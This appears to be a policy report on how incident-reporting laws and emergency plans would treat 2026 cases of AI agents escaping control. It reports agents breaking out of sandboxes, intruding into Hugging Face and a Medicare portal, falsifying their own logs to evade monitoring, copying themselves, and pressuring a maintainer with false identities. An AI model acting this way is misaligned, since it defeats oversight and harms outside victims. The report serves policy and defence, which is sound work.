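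### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators on 10 August that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The San Francisco news site Mission Local says SB 53 did not cover the later incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta either.

Three of the four categories clearly did not apply. Nobody had stolen OpenAI's weights, nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agents were outside OpenAI's control for a time, but the loss-of-control category also requires an injury.

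The category for deception is less clear. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* nonetheless reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local reports that METR's investigation found the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which sounds very much like deception to get around monitoring.

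OpenAI could still argue that the false logs did not show "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the law does not explain, and reasonable officials could disagree about whether they did. But Snow's opinion should not settle the question, because he gave it 16 days before METR published its findings. SB 53 lets developers amend a report when they learn more, but it has no procedure for an official to revisit a case if the developer never filed a report.

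Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the incident would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The vetoed bill's definition of an incident was close to New York's original one and included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. Wiener is probably right that the agents' behaviour would have qualified, though OpenAI could have disputed whether it increased the risk of critical harm.

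An injury threshold is especially unsuitable for software that copies itself, because the best time to act is before it has hurt anyone. The reporting deadline adds further delay. If the number of copies doubled every three days, it would grow 32-fold during California's 15-day period and double during New York's 72-hour period.

### The rules applied to three cases

In the table's third case, which is hypothetical, somebody retrains an open-weight model to spread and releases it anonymously. The model copies itself across thousands of home devices and reaches one hospital, where it slows some computers. For the two real cases, the table also gives the date by which OpenAI would have had to report under each law if the incident had met that law's threshold. The deadlines are counted from 12 August for Medicare, when OpenAI had documented the intrusion, and from 20 July for Hugging Face, when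 it recognised the agents as its own.

| Rule | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Home devices and one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber rules, binding the victim | Services Australia to ASD, as soon as possible | No general US duty in force; under CIRCIA, perhaps Hugging Face to CISA within 72 hours | Householders: none. Hospital: to the national recipient, within 12 to 72 hours where a rule applies |
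| California's SB 53 | Apparently no duty; otherwise OpenAI to the state by 27 August | No duty, according to the state; otherwise by 4 August | Probably no duty, because the model is too small |
| New York's RAISE Act, had it been in force | Probably no duty; otherwise OpenAI to the state by 15 August | Probably no duty; otherwise by 23 July | Probably no duty, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act and code | Doubtful; under the five-day deadline, OpenAI to the AI Office by 17 August | Possible; under the five-day deadline, by 25 July | Probably no duty, unless the model exceeds the EU's lower threshold |

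In the Medicare case, the only clear duty to report fell on the victim, Services Australia. Under Australian government policy, federal agencies are to report cyber incidents to ASD as soon as possible after discovering them. Services Australia did so on the day it confirmed the vulnerability, but it knew about the intrusion only because OpenAI had chosen to email it. The hypothetical deadlines for OpenAI under the three laws all fall at least two weeks before that email, but none of the laws would have required the company to notify Australia.

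Soon after the Hugging Face attack, KQED reported that it was unclear whether the agents had taken customers' or partners' data. If they had taken Europeans' personal data, EU privacy law could have required Hugging Face to inform a data protection authority within 72 hours. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but SB 53 did not require this unless the incident met the threshold.

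#### Why the model in the third case is too small

A common rule of thumb makes it possible to estimate whether a model exceeds the thresholds. The number of operations used to train it, *C*, is roughly

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Anthropic's test agent installed on each device, has 8 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

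6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

This is less than 1 per cent of California's threshold and about 7 per cent of the EU's. A model with 30 billion parameters, the largest size Zhou and Freeman considered for cheap devices, would need about 560 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold and about 56 trillion to reach the EU's. The EU figure is much closer to the amounts developers already use.

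The thresholds therefore exclude most of the models that could fit on low-end hardware. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be needed. For now, the law encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require them to.

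If the model in the third case were above a threshold, its original developer might have to report once the harm was serious enough. But the developer would first have to learn that the software descended from its model, and it could argue that a version retrained by a stranger was no longer its own. The stranger would not normally have a duty under SB 53, because retraining someone else's small model does not make a person a frontier developer.

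The hospital's duty to report depends on its location. A European hospital would probably have to send a first warning within 24 hours. A British one would have to report within 72 hours if the slow computers seriously affected care, and an Australian one might have only 12 hours. An American hospital does not yet have a general duty to report to CISA. Federal health privacy law would require a report if the AI had exposed patients' records, but it allows up to 60 days.

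### Did any developer file a report in 2026?

The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a report about the German wiki that OpenAI's agents hijacked. The filing suggests that the company did not think the AI Act's exemption for testing clearly applied, or that it preferred not to rely on it. It also shows that an AI developer can notify a regulator of an incident in which nobody was hurt.

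No incident report under SB 53 is publicly known, but some may have been filed, because the law exempts them from California's public records rules. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". If the state has received no reports, outsiders cannot tell whether no incident met the threshold or companies ignored their duty to report.

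California's Office of Emergency Services must send legislators an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the first is due on 1 January 2027. The state's page for the summary, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, does not yet list one. Even a summary that recorded no incidents would be informative, after a year in which three of the largest developers disclosed intrusions.

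Large developers that violate California's SB 53 face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. By comparison, OpenAI promised a $1 billion fund for cyber defences after the Medicare case. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, enforces SB 53 but can also use other laws. In November he sued OpenAI, seeking to hold it legally responsible for its agents' attacks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

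New York had received no reports under the RAISE Act, since its reporting duty had not yet begun.

### What the rules leave out

#### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have done harm but did not, such as when an agent finds a way out of its sandbox and stops there. KQED describes two cases from 2026. In April, an early Mythos model from Anthropic got out of an isolated system and sent a message, as a researcher had asked it to. It then built a route to the wider internet, which was not part of the request. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a website for sharing code.

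Neither event clearly met SB 53's threshold. CIRCIA would not require a report, since its reporting duty falls on victims and these events had no obvious victim. NIS2 defines near misses but makes reporting them voluntary. Yet an agency that received reports of several such escapes might learn which safeguards were failing before an AI agent reached anyone else's computer.

#### Incidents that a developer has not looked for

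SB 53's reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and the law sets no limit on how long discovery can take. A company with poor monitoring could therefore comply while reporting almost nothing. OpenAI may have taken almost eight weeks to discover the Medicare intrusion.

OpenAI has asked California to close part of this gap. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past a third party's security. That requirement would have applied to the tests in which several of the 2026 intrusions began.

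Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries describe what a company thinks might go wrong, so a company could submit one without mentioning an escape that it considered minor.

Voluntary investigations are a limited substitute. According to Mission Local, OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to examine only 18 days of activity around the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. Their report established a great deal about the agents, but a regulator would also want to know what managers knew and when.

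#### Victims abroad

The AI laws specify which authority developers must inform, usually one in their own state or in a market where they sell their models. They do not require developers to inform the victim. SB 53 allows California to pass a report to its legislature, governor and state agencies and to the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments.

If the Medicare intrusion had met the threshold, OpenAI could have complied by notifying California's government, even if Services Australia remained unaware. The state or the US federal government might have warned Australia as an ally, but this law would not have required either to do so. A country without a close relationship with the United States would have had less reason to expect a warning.

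#### Home devices and copies without an owner

None of the cyber rules in the table requires a householder to report an infected device, and most would not know what to report. Internet providers may notice unusual traffic, but they generally have to report only incidents that affect their own services.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 may partly fill this gap. From 11 September 2026, it was due to require makers of connected products to report actively exploited flaws in them within 24 hours. This could cover a television box with an open debugging port. But the Act defines active exploitation as the work of a "malicious actor", which fits a criminal better than a rogue agent trying to finish a task. The rule also works only if officials can find the manufacturer and the manufacturer still monitors a product it sold for $55.

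Some copies might have no victim who knows about them and no developer who must report them. For example, an agent could rent a server with stolen money and run a small open-weight model on it. The hosting company might have to report a break-in to its systems, but the agent would not need to break in, and the company would see it as a paying customer.

SB 53 allows any member of the public to report a critical safety incident, so a security researcher who found such a copy could report it to California. The state must review reports from developers, but it only "may" review those from the public. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Its recommendations will cover the definitions of frontier models and developers, which could extend the law to smaller models, but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

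#### Reports that do not reach the cyber agency

A developer's report may go to an office that does not respond to intrusions. In New York it will go to the Department of Financial Services, and in the EU to the AI Office. Britain's rules for essential services require regulators to share incident notices with the national cyber response team, but SB 53 lets California officials decide whether to pass a report to the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety.

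Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* shows that California's portal for developers' reports is on the website of the state's cyber centre. Staff there could compare a developer's report with reports from victims in the state, but they would still need to contact CISA about victims elsewhere. The Super Intelligence Force is examining whether a federal duty should apply to the laboratories.

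The opposite problem could arise with reports from victims. In November, CISA introduced a more detailed form to help its analysts recognise related attacks. The form sorts an intruder's methods according to MITRE ATT&CK, which works well when the intruder repeats the same techniques. But if two copies of the same AI broke into a school and a water utility in different ways, the reports might look unrelated. A record of the model's files or instructions could connect them, but most victims wouldn't think to look for these unless they already knew an AI was involved.

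### The case against wider duties

A duty to report more incidents could make the important ones harder to find. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that companies warned CISA its proposed definition would flood the agency with low-impact reports. They also complained that the rule covered too many organisations and overlapped with other reporting duties. CISA expected about 210,000 reports by 2033, and it has lost almost a third of its staff since making that estimate.

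Another objection is the expense, which CISA estimated for its proposal at about $2.6 billion over 11 years, shared between companies and the government. During an outbreak, reporting would also take up the time of the people trying to contain it. A small hospital might have one employee who can both search for copies and complete the forms, and that person may know very little worth reporting in the first 24 hours.

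These objections carry less weight against duties on AI developers, because few companies train models above the thresholds. Even so, OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack covered billions of runs. If the company had to report every attempt by an agent to open a blocked connection, California's officials would soon stop reading the reports. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reason to have a threshold, but it doesn't justify excluding a successful intrusion into another company.

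Reports can also help attackers, because a useful report describes how the intruder got in, and the same flaw may still be open on thousands of other machines. Keeping reports confidential reduces this risk but does not remove it, since a collection of them is an attractive target. In January 2024 an intruder entered a CISA system that held security assessments of American chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that anyone had taken the data, but warned that unauthorised access was possible.

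Finally, a reporting duty that begins when a company discovers an incident can discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI's search of its old records led to calls for criminal penalties, and another company might decide it is safer to keep fewer records. Heavier penalties for late reports would strengthen that incentive unless the law also required developers to monitor their agents and keep the logs.

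## What would a response plan for an uncontrolled AI contain?

A response plan would have to settle which signs count as a warning, who must report them, what triggers an emergency response, who may order which measures, and how officials would know when it was safe to lift them. Researchers have published proposals for each of these, but most assume that a company runs the AI and can be told what to do, and few deal with copies that have no owner.

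*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt at such planning, examines whether the US government could cope with three emergencies: an AI that escapes human control, the foreign theft of a powerful model's weights, and users who get past a public model's safeguards to make biological weapons. In the loss-of-control scenario, a company under pressure from competitors lets a new model automate much of its research, although its safety staff fear the model may soon be able to break out and copy itself to another data centre. Some alarmed employees do not know whom in government to tell.

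The study's ten recommendations include a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, government inspectors inside the companies, a dedicated emergency unit, triggers fixed in advance, and regular drills. The United States has since done some of this. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors, who are less independent than government inspectors because the companies hire them. The Super Intelligence Force is building a way for laboratories to warn the government, and the United States and China have announced an incident channel. But the US government has not published a trigger for an emergency response or named anyone who can declare an emergency.

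### Warning

The Institute for Security and Technology applies a method called "indications and warning" to loss of control over AI. Intelligence analysts use the method to get early notice of an invasion. They list what an army would probably do beforehand, such as moving fuel and field hospitals towards a border, and then watch for it. An indicator is a behaviour that would in theory signal danger, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has happened.

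Five of the institute's seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. The other two are an AI competently pursuing the wrong goal in a situation its training did not cover, and its behaviour drifting away from what its developers intended as they keep updating and using it. The institute developed the list through four closed meetings with companies and researchers in 2025, interviews and two crisis exercises. It concludes that all seven have already appeared in experiments, academic research or real products, but acknowledges that there is no hard evidence yet that AI can cause a full loss of control.

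The institute then grades the evidence from 0 to 5.

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern across products or purposes |
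| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, large-scale harm with few ways to contain it |

The Hugging Face attack does not fit the scale well. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation, which suggests Level 1. But they also falsified logs, coordinated in ways that got around human control, and broke into another company's systems. Those are at least three indicators in one case, with concealment and harm, which suggests Level 4. The scale treats tests and the outside world as separate, but many of the 2026 incidents began in tests and ended on other people's computers. Grading each incident by where its effects occurred would solve this.

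A warning system also needs somebody to collect the evidence. Parnes counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four laboratories disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which affected an outside party. By his own tally, the true number of incidents is more than 80. Some came to light late. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody noticed for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model.

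Government testers also had relevant evidence. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes July tests in which the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs. In one run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure is not a failure rate for ordinary products. Still, an office that had combined this result with the laboratories' cases could have warned of a pattern in August, more than a month before Australia's prime minister heard about the Medicare intrusion. According to the article, countries still lack a common record of such near misses.

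The method would work less well against copies with no owner, because several indicators concern how an AI treats the people who run it. An abandoned copy has no operator to deceive and no developer keeping a log. Analysts would have to rely on signs that outsiders can see, such as unusual downloads of model weights, stolen accounts with model providers, or the same notes appearing on unrelated machines. Hosting companies and internet providers are better placed than AI laboratories to notice these signs.

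### Reporting

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a law requiring companies to write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model. The requirement is modelled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. The case would be a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. For instance, to show that a model could not help a non-specialist find and exploit software flaws, the company might run an experiment in which people with access to the model did no better than people without it.

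An incident would then be "any event which weakens a claim" in the case. The company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering one, and the agency would coordinate containment if necessary. Afterwards the agency could examine the model to find the cause and require all relevant companies to strengthen their safeguards.

This definition suits replication much better than one based on injuries. If a company had claimed that its model could not copy itself to another computer unaided, a single harmless copy would be reportable. Nuclear operators already report this way. In 2024, one told the US regulator that a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was in danger.

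The proposal also gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible, since they would have to report only events that weaken a claim they have made. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. He does not specify how strong the evidence against a claim must be before the company has to report.

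As written, the scheme would not have covered the Medicare or Hugging Face intrusions, because it applies only to models released to the public. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write similar cases for models they use internally. With that extension, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare intrusion by about 13 August, four weeks before it emailed Australia. But this deadline, like California's, would be counted only from discovery, and the report would have gone to an American agency rather than Australia.

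Ortega leaves open-weight models for future research, though he suggests that whoever hosts one might be responsible for reporting. Nobody would have to report a copy on a hijacked television box. The last phase of the response plan could still help, because an agency that had studied a captured copy could require other developers to test for the same ability before releasing a model.

### Escalation

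In 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk. Detection depended mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, although a model may behave differently during testing. The study recommends a shared definition of loss of control, agreed criteria for detecting it, tracking of computing resources, and protected channels for employees to raise concerns. It also recommends that developers write and practise escalation procedures.

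The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill proposed in July 2026, would require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms into advanced AI systems. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss-of-control event, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill would also require incident reports and the preservation of forensic records, according to DW.

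The figures are easy to apply but, like California's injury threshold, would often be reached too late. The bill's separate trigger for loss of control could apply earlier if officials agreed on what "loss of control" meant. That trigger might have covered the Hugging Face attack, in which nobody died.

DW points out that the government would still rely on companies to cooperate and that a sufficiently capable model might bypass the switch. A shutdown order also would not stop an open-weight model that was already spreading.

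A plan could base its emergency trigger on the AI's spread. For example, officials might declare an emergency once responders had confirmed working copies in two unrelated organisations and no known operator could stop them. Officials would not need to wait for injuries, prove intent or know who released the AI.

### Containment and recovery

Gruetzemacher's framework covers the stages after an alarm and applies only to catastrophic cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A response plan is no use if regaining control is impossible, so governments can only work beforehand to make such a situation recoverable. For the extremely costly cases, he distinguishes an AI that works against its controllers from an accident, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. He also divides the measures into three classes.

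| Class | If the AI resists control | If the cause is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems | Automatic switch-offs and points at which a person must approve the next step |
| 1 | Dividing networks and denying the AI computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and division of national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

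Under one proposal, measures against a hostile AI would need approval at progressively higher levels of government and would stay in place until someone had verified that the threat was gone. Automatic circuit-breakers for accidents would be designed to fail safely, so that a system disconnects if anything tampers with them.

Gruetzemacher suggests that officials use a class of measures only when the damage from the incident is of roughly the same order as the damage the measures would do. In practice, they would also have to allow for the chance of a false alarm or an ineffective measure. A simple version of the calculation is to act when

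*p* × *q* × *D* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the AI is really out of control, *q* the probability that the measure would then work, *D* the damage it would prevent and *C* the damage it would cause. Suppose that disconnecting a region's data centres would cost $2 billion, and officials put *p* at 50 per cent and *q* at 40 per cent. They should disconnect them only if that would prevent more than $10 billion in damage. If better evidence raised *p* to 90 per cent, the threshold would fall to about $5.6 billion. Good verification can therefore justify earlier action, but Gruetzemacher leaves both detection and verification out of his framework.

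None of the known incidents of 2026 meets his definition, because the developers could stop their own agents. An automatic circuit-breaker might still have helped at Hugging Face by halting the evaluation as soon as agents reached an address outside the test environment. It would have been less useful in the Medicare case, because that agent needed the internet for its task.

Gruetzemacher's closest scenario to copies with no owner is a swarm of modestly capable agents that replicate across cloud services and consumer devices. The agents are hard to eradicate because they are numerous and adaptable. The Class 1 measures assume that the AI depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that this may not hold if the AI has spread to consumer systems. He also acknowledges that no country could manage a widely distributed incident without either getting foreign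 cooperation or violating other countries' sovereignty, and he does not work out how countries would cooperate.

#### Surviving the response

The step after containment, which he calls neutralisation, is to remove the threat, including any dormant copies, before anyone lifts the restrictions. He suggests first restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" while responders check them. A data centre could do this, but the owner of a cheap television box probably could not.

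Gruetzemacher emphasizes resilience. Some measures would keep humans in physical control, for example by giving every large power station a shutdown mechanism that hacking alone cannot bypass. Others would help people live through containment by providing backup power and reserves of food and medicine. These supplies lower *C* in the calculation above, so officials could act sooner and a false alarm would do less harm. A hospital that can work for several days without a network is also better prepared for ordinary outages like those of November 2026.

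This part of the plan does not depend on who owns the copies or whether anyone can identify them. Gruetzemacher considers it politically easier than slowing AI development, but he notes that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe.

### China's emergency plans

China's general emergency plan, the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, lists AI security with earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security as areas that require "mass monitoring and prevention". A commentary in The Strategist that calls for an Australian AI crisis plan describes China as the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level.

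Technical Committee 260, the national body that writes cybersecurity standards, followed with a more detailed guide for generative AI providers in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks, model tampering and hidden backdoors, into ten categories and four levels of severity (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). It recommends automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

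The plan divides a response into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Chinese law uses the same four phases for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics, so officials would not have to learn a new procedure. China also has a published severity scale for generative AI, whereas the American, British and Australian cyber scales have no grade for it.

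But most of the guide is advisory. The binding rules mostly apply before release, when providers of certain public AI services must register their models and pass a security assessment. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese regulation mainly targets harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. A separate governance framework mentions loss of control, and its 2025 update made preventing it a principle, but the framework is not binding.

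It is not publicly clear who in the Chinese government would declare an AI emergency, whether officials have rehearsed for one, or whether they have used the guide in a serious incident. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication without publishing the results. Because the guide is for service providers, it would be hard to apply to AI copies that have no provider, although the national plan might give local authorities a reason to look for them.

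Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make companies adopt policies that specify extra safeguards once a model reaches certain dangerous abilities. They compare this to building codes for fire resistance rather than to fire escapes. The policies could make an outbreak less likely, but would not cover what officials should do during one.

### A new plan or an annex?

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) restates the American approach, which is to add AI to "existing incident response doctrine". In keeping with this approach, the October practices refer throughout to NIST's general cybersecurity guidance, according to National Law Review. They also define a near miss as an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

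The Japan AI Safety Institute argues that existing frameworks do not adequately address "uncontrollable abnormal behavior" or decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. It warns that responders who cannot tell how far an incident extends may shut down much more than they need to. Its own framework therefore covers how well people can observe and contain an AI system.

An annex to the ordinary cyber plan is still the better choice, although the objection is right about what cyber plans lack. In the first hours, responders may not know that they are dealing with an AI, so a plan that took effect only after they had confirmed this would start too late. They should begin with the cyber plan and turn to the annex when they find signs of an autonomous agent. The annex would name who can declare an emergency, who examines a captured model, who contacts other governments and who decides that the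 outbreak is over.

### Voluntary or mandatory duties

Voluntary guidance is quicker to produce and easier to revise than a law. NIST and its partners published their practices three months after the Hugging Face attack. Being easy to revise is useful for technical advice because agents' abilities change quickly.

Notification is different because a company may have to report something that embarrasses it or exposes it to a lawsuit. The long delays of 2026 are strong evidence that goodwill is not enough. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have been privately planning for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They see no chance of regulation passing now but want to influence the laws that would follow a catastrophe. OpenAI told Axios that its exercises cover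 a range of scenarios and that it treats none of them as inevitable.

If legislators wait for a catastrophe, they will write the rules in a hurry, advised by the companies that prepared most thoroughly. A narrow duty to notify the government and the victim could pass separately from wider regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic have told Australian legislators that they would welcome such a duty.

### Government expertise or reliance on laboratories

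Developers know their models best and hold the records of what their agents did, so a government without its own specialists has to rely on them, as Australia did in the Medicare case. CNAS (2025) calls AI risk management "A Public Problem in Private Hands" and names incident response as one of three key capacities, along with awareness of the situation and the ability to change policy quickly.

The laboratories lose most of their advantage if the model is open-weight. Its developer has no records of what other people's copies do, and a government team can download the same weights. Specialists could study the most capable open models before an outbreak, learn which defences stop them and prepare advice for victims. Participants in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise wanted this kind of rapid analysis but found that the government lacked it.

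Crisis exercises can prepare ministers to decide faster, but ministers will still need such a team to tell them whether the model involved can spread. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe ran with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials per country acted as cabinet members in a simulated crisis.

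### The misuse of emergency powers

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants ministers to have legal powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to models, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. In May 2026, British MPs proposed an amendment on emergency shutdowns, which the government had not then approved, according to TechRound.

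Such powers could save time, but a government could also use them to punish a company it disliked, favour a competitor or cut off foreign users. Vague triggers and secrecy would make such misuse easier. "Loss of control" still has several definitions, and the public never saw the evidence for the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Gruetzemacher adds that, in the longer term, a recovery would be inadequate if it restored the infrastructure but concentrated power.

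Legislators could reduce the danger of mistaken emergency orders without making the powers too slow to use. An order might take effect at once but expire after a few days unless a court renewed it. The law could require ministers to state their technical grounds in writing, get an independent assessment as soon as possible and publish an account afterwards. The government could also compensate businesses that lost money because of a mistaken order, which would give officials a reason to check their evidence.

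These limits would matter even more in an outbreak of AI copies with no owner. Powers over AI developers would be of little use, and the government would need to direct internet providers, hosting companies and sellers of insecure devices instead. An order to block a type of connection or disconnect all television boxes of a particular model could affect millions of households that had never used an AI agent.
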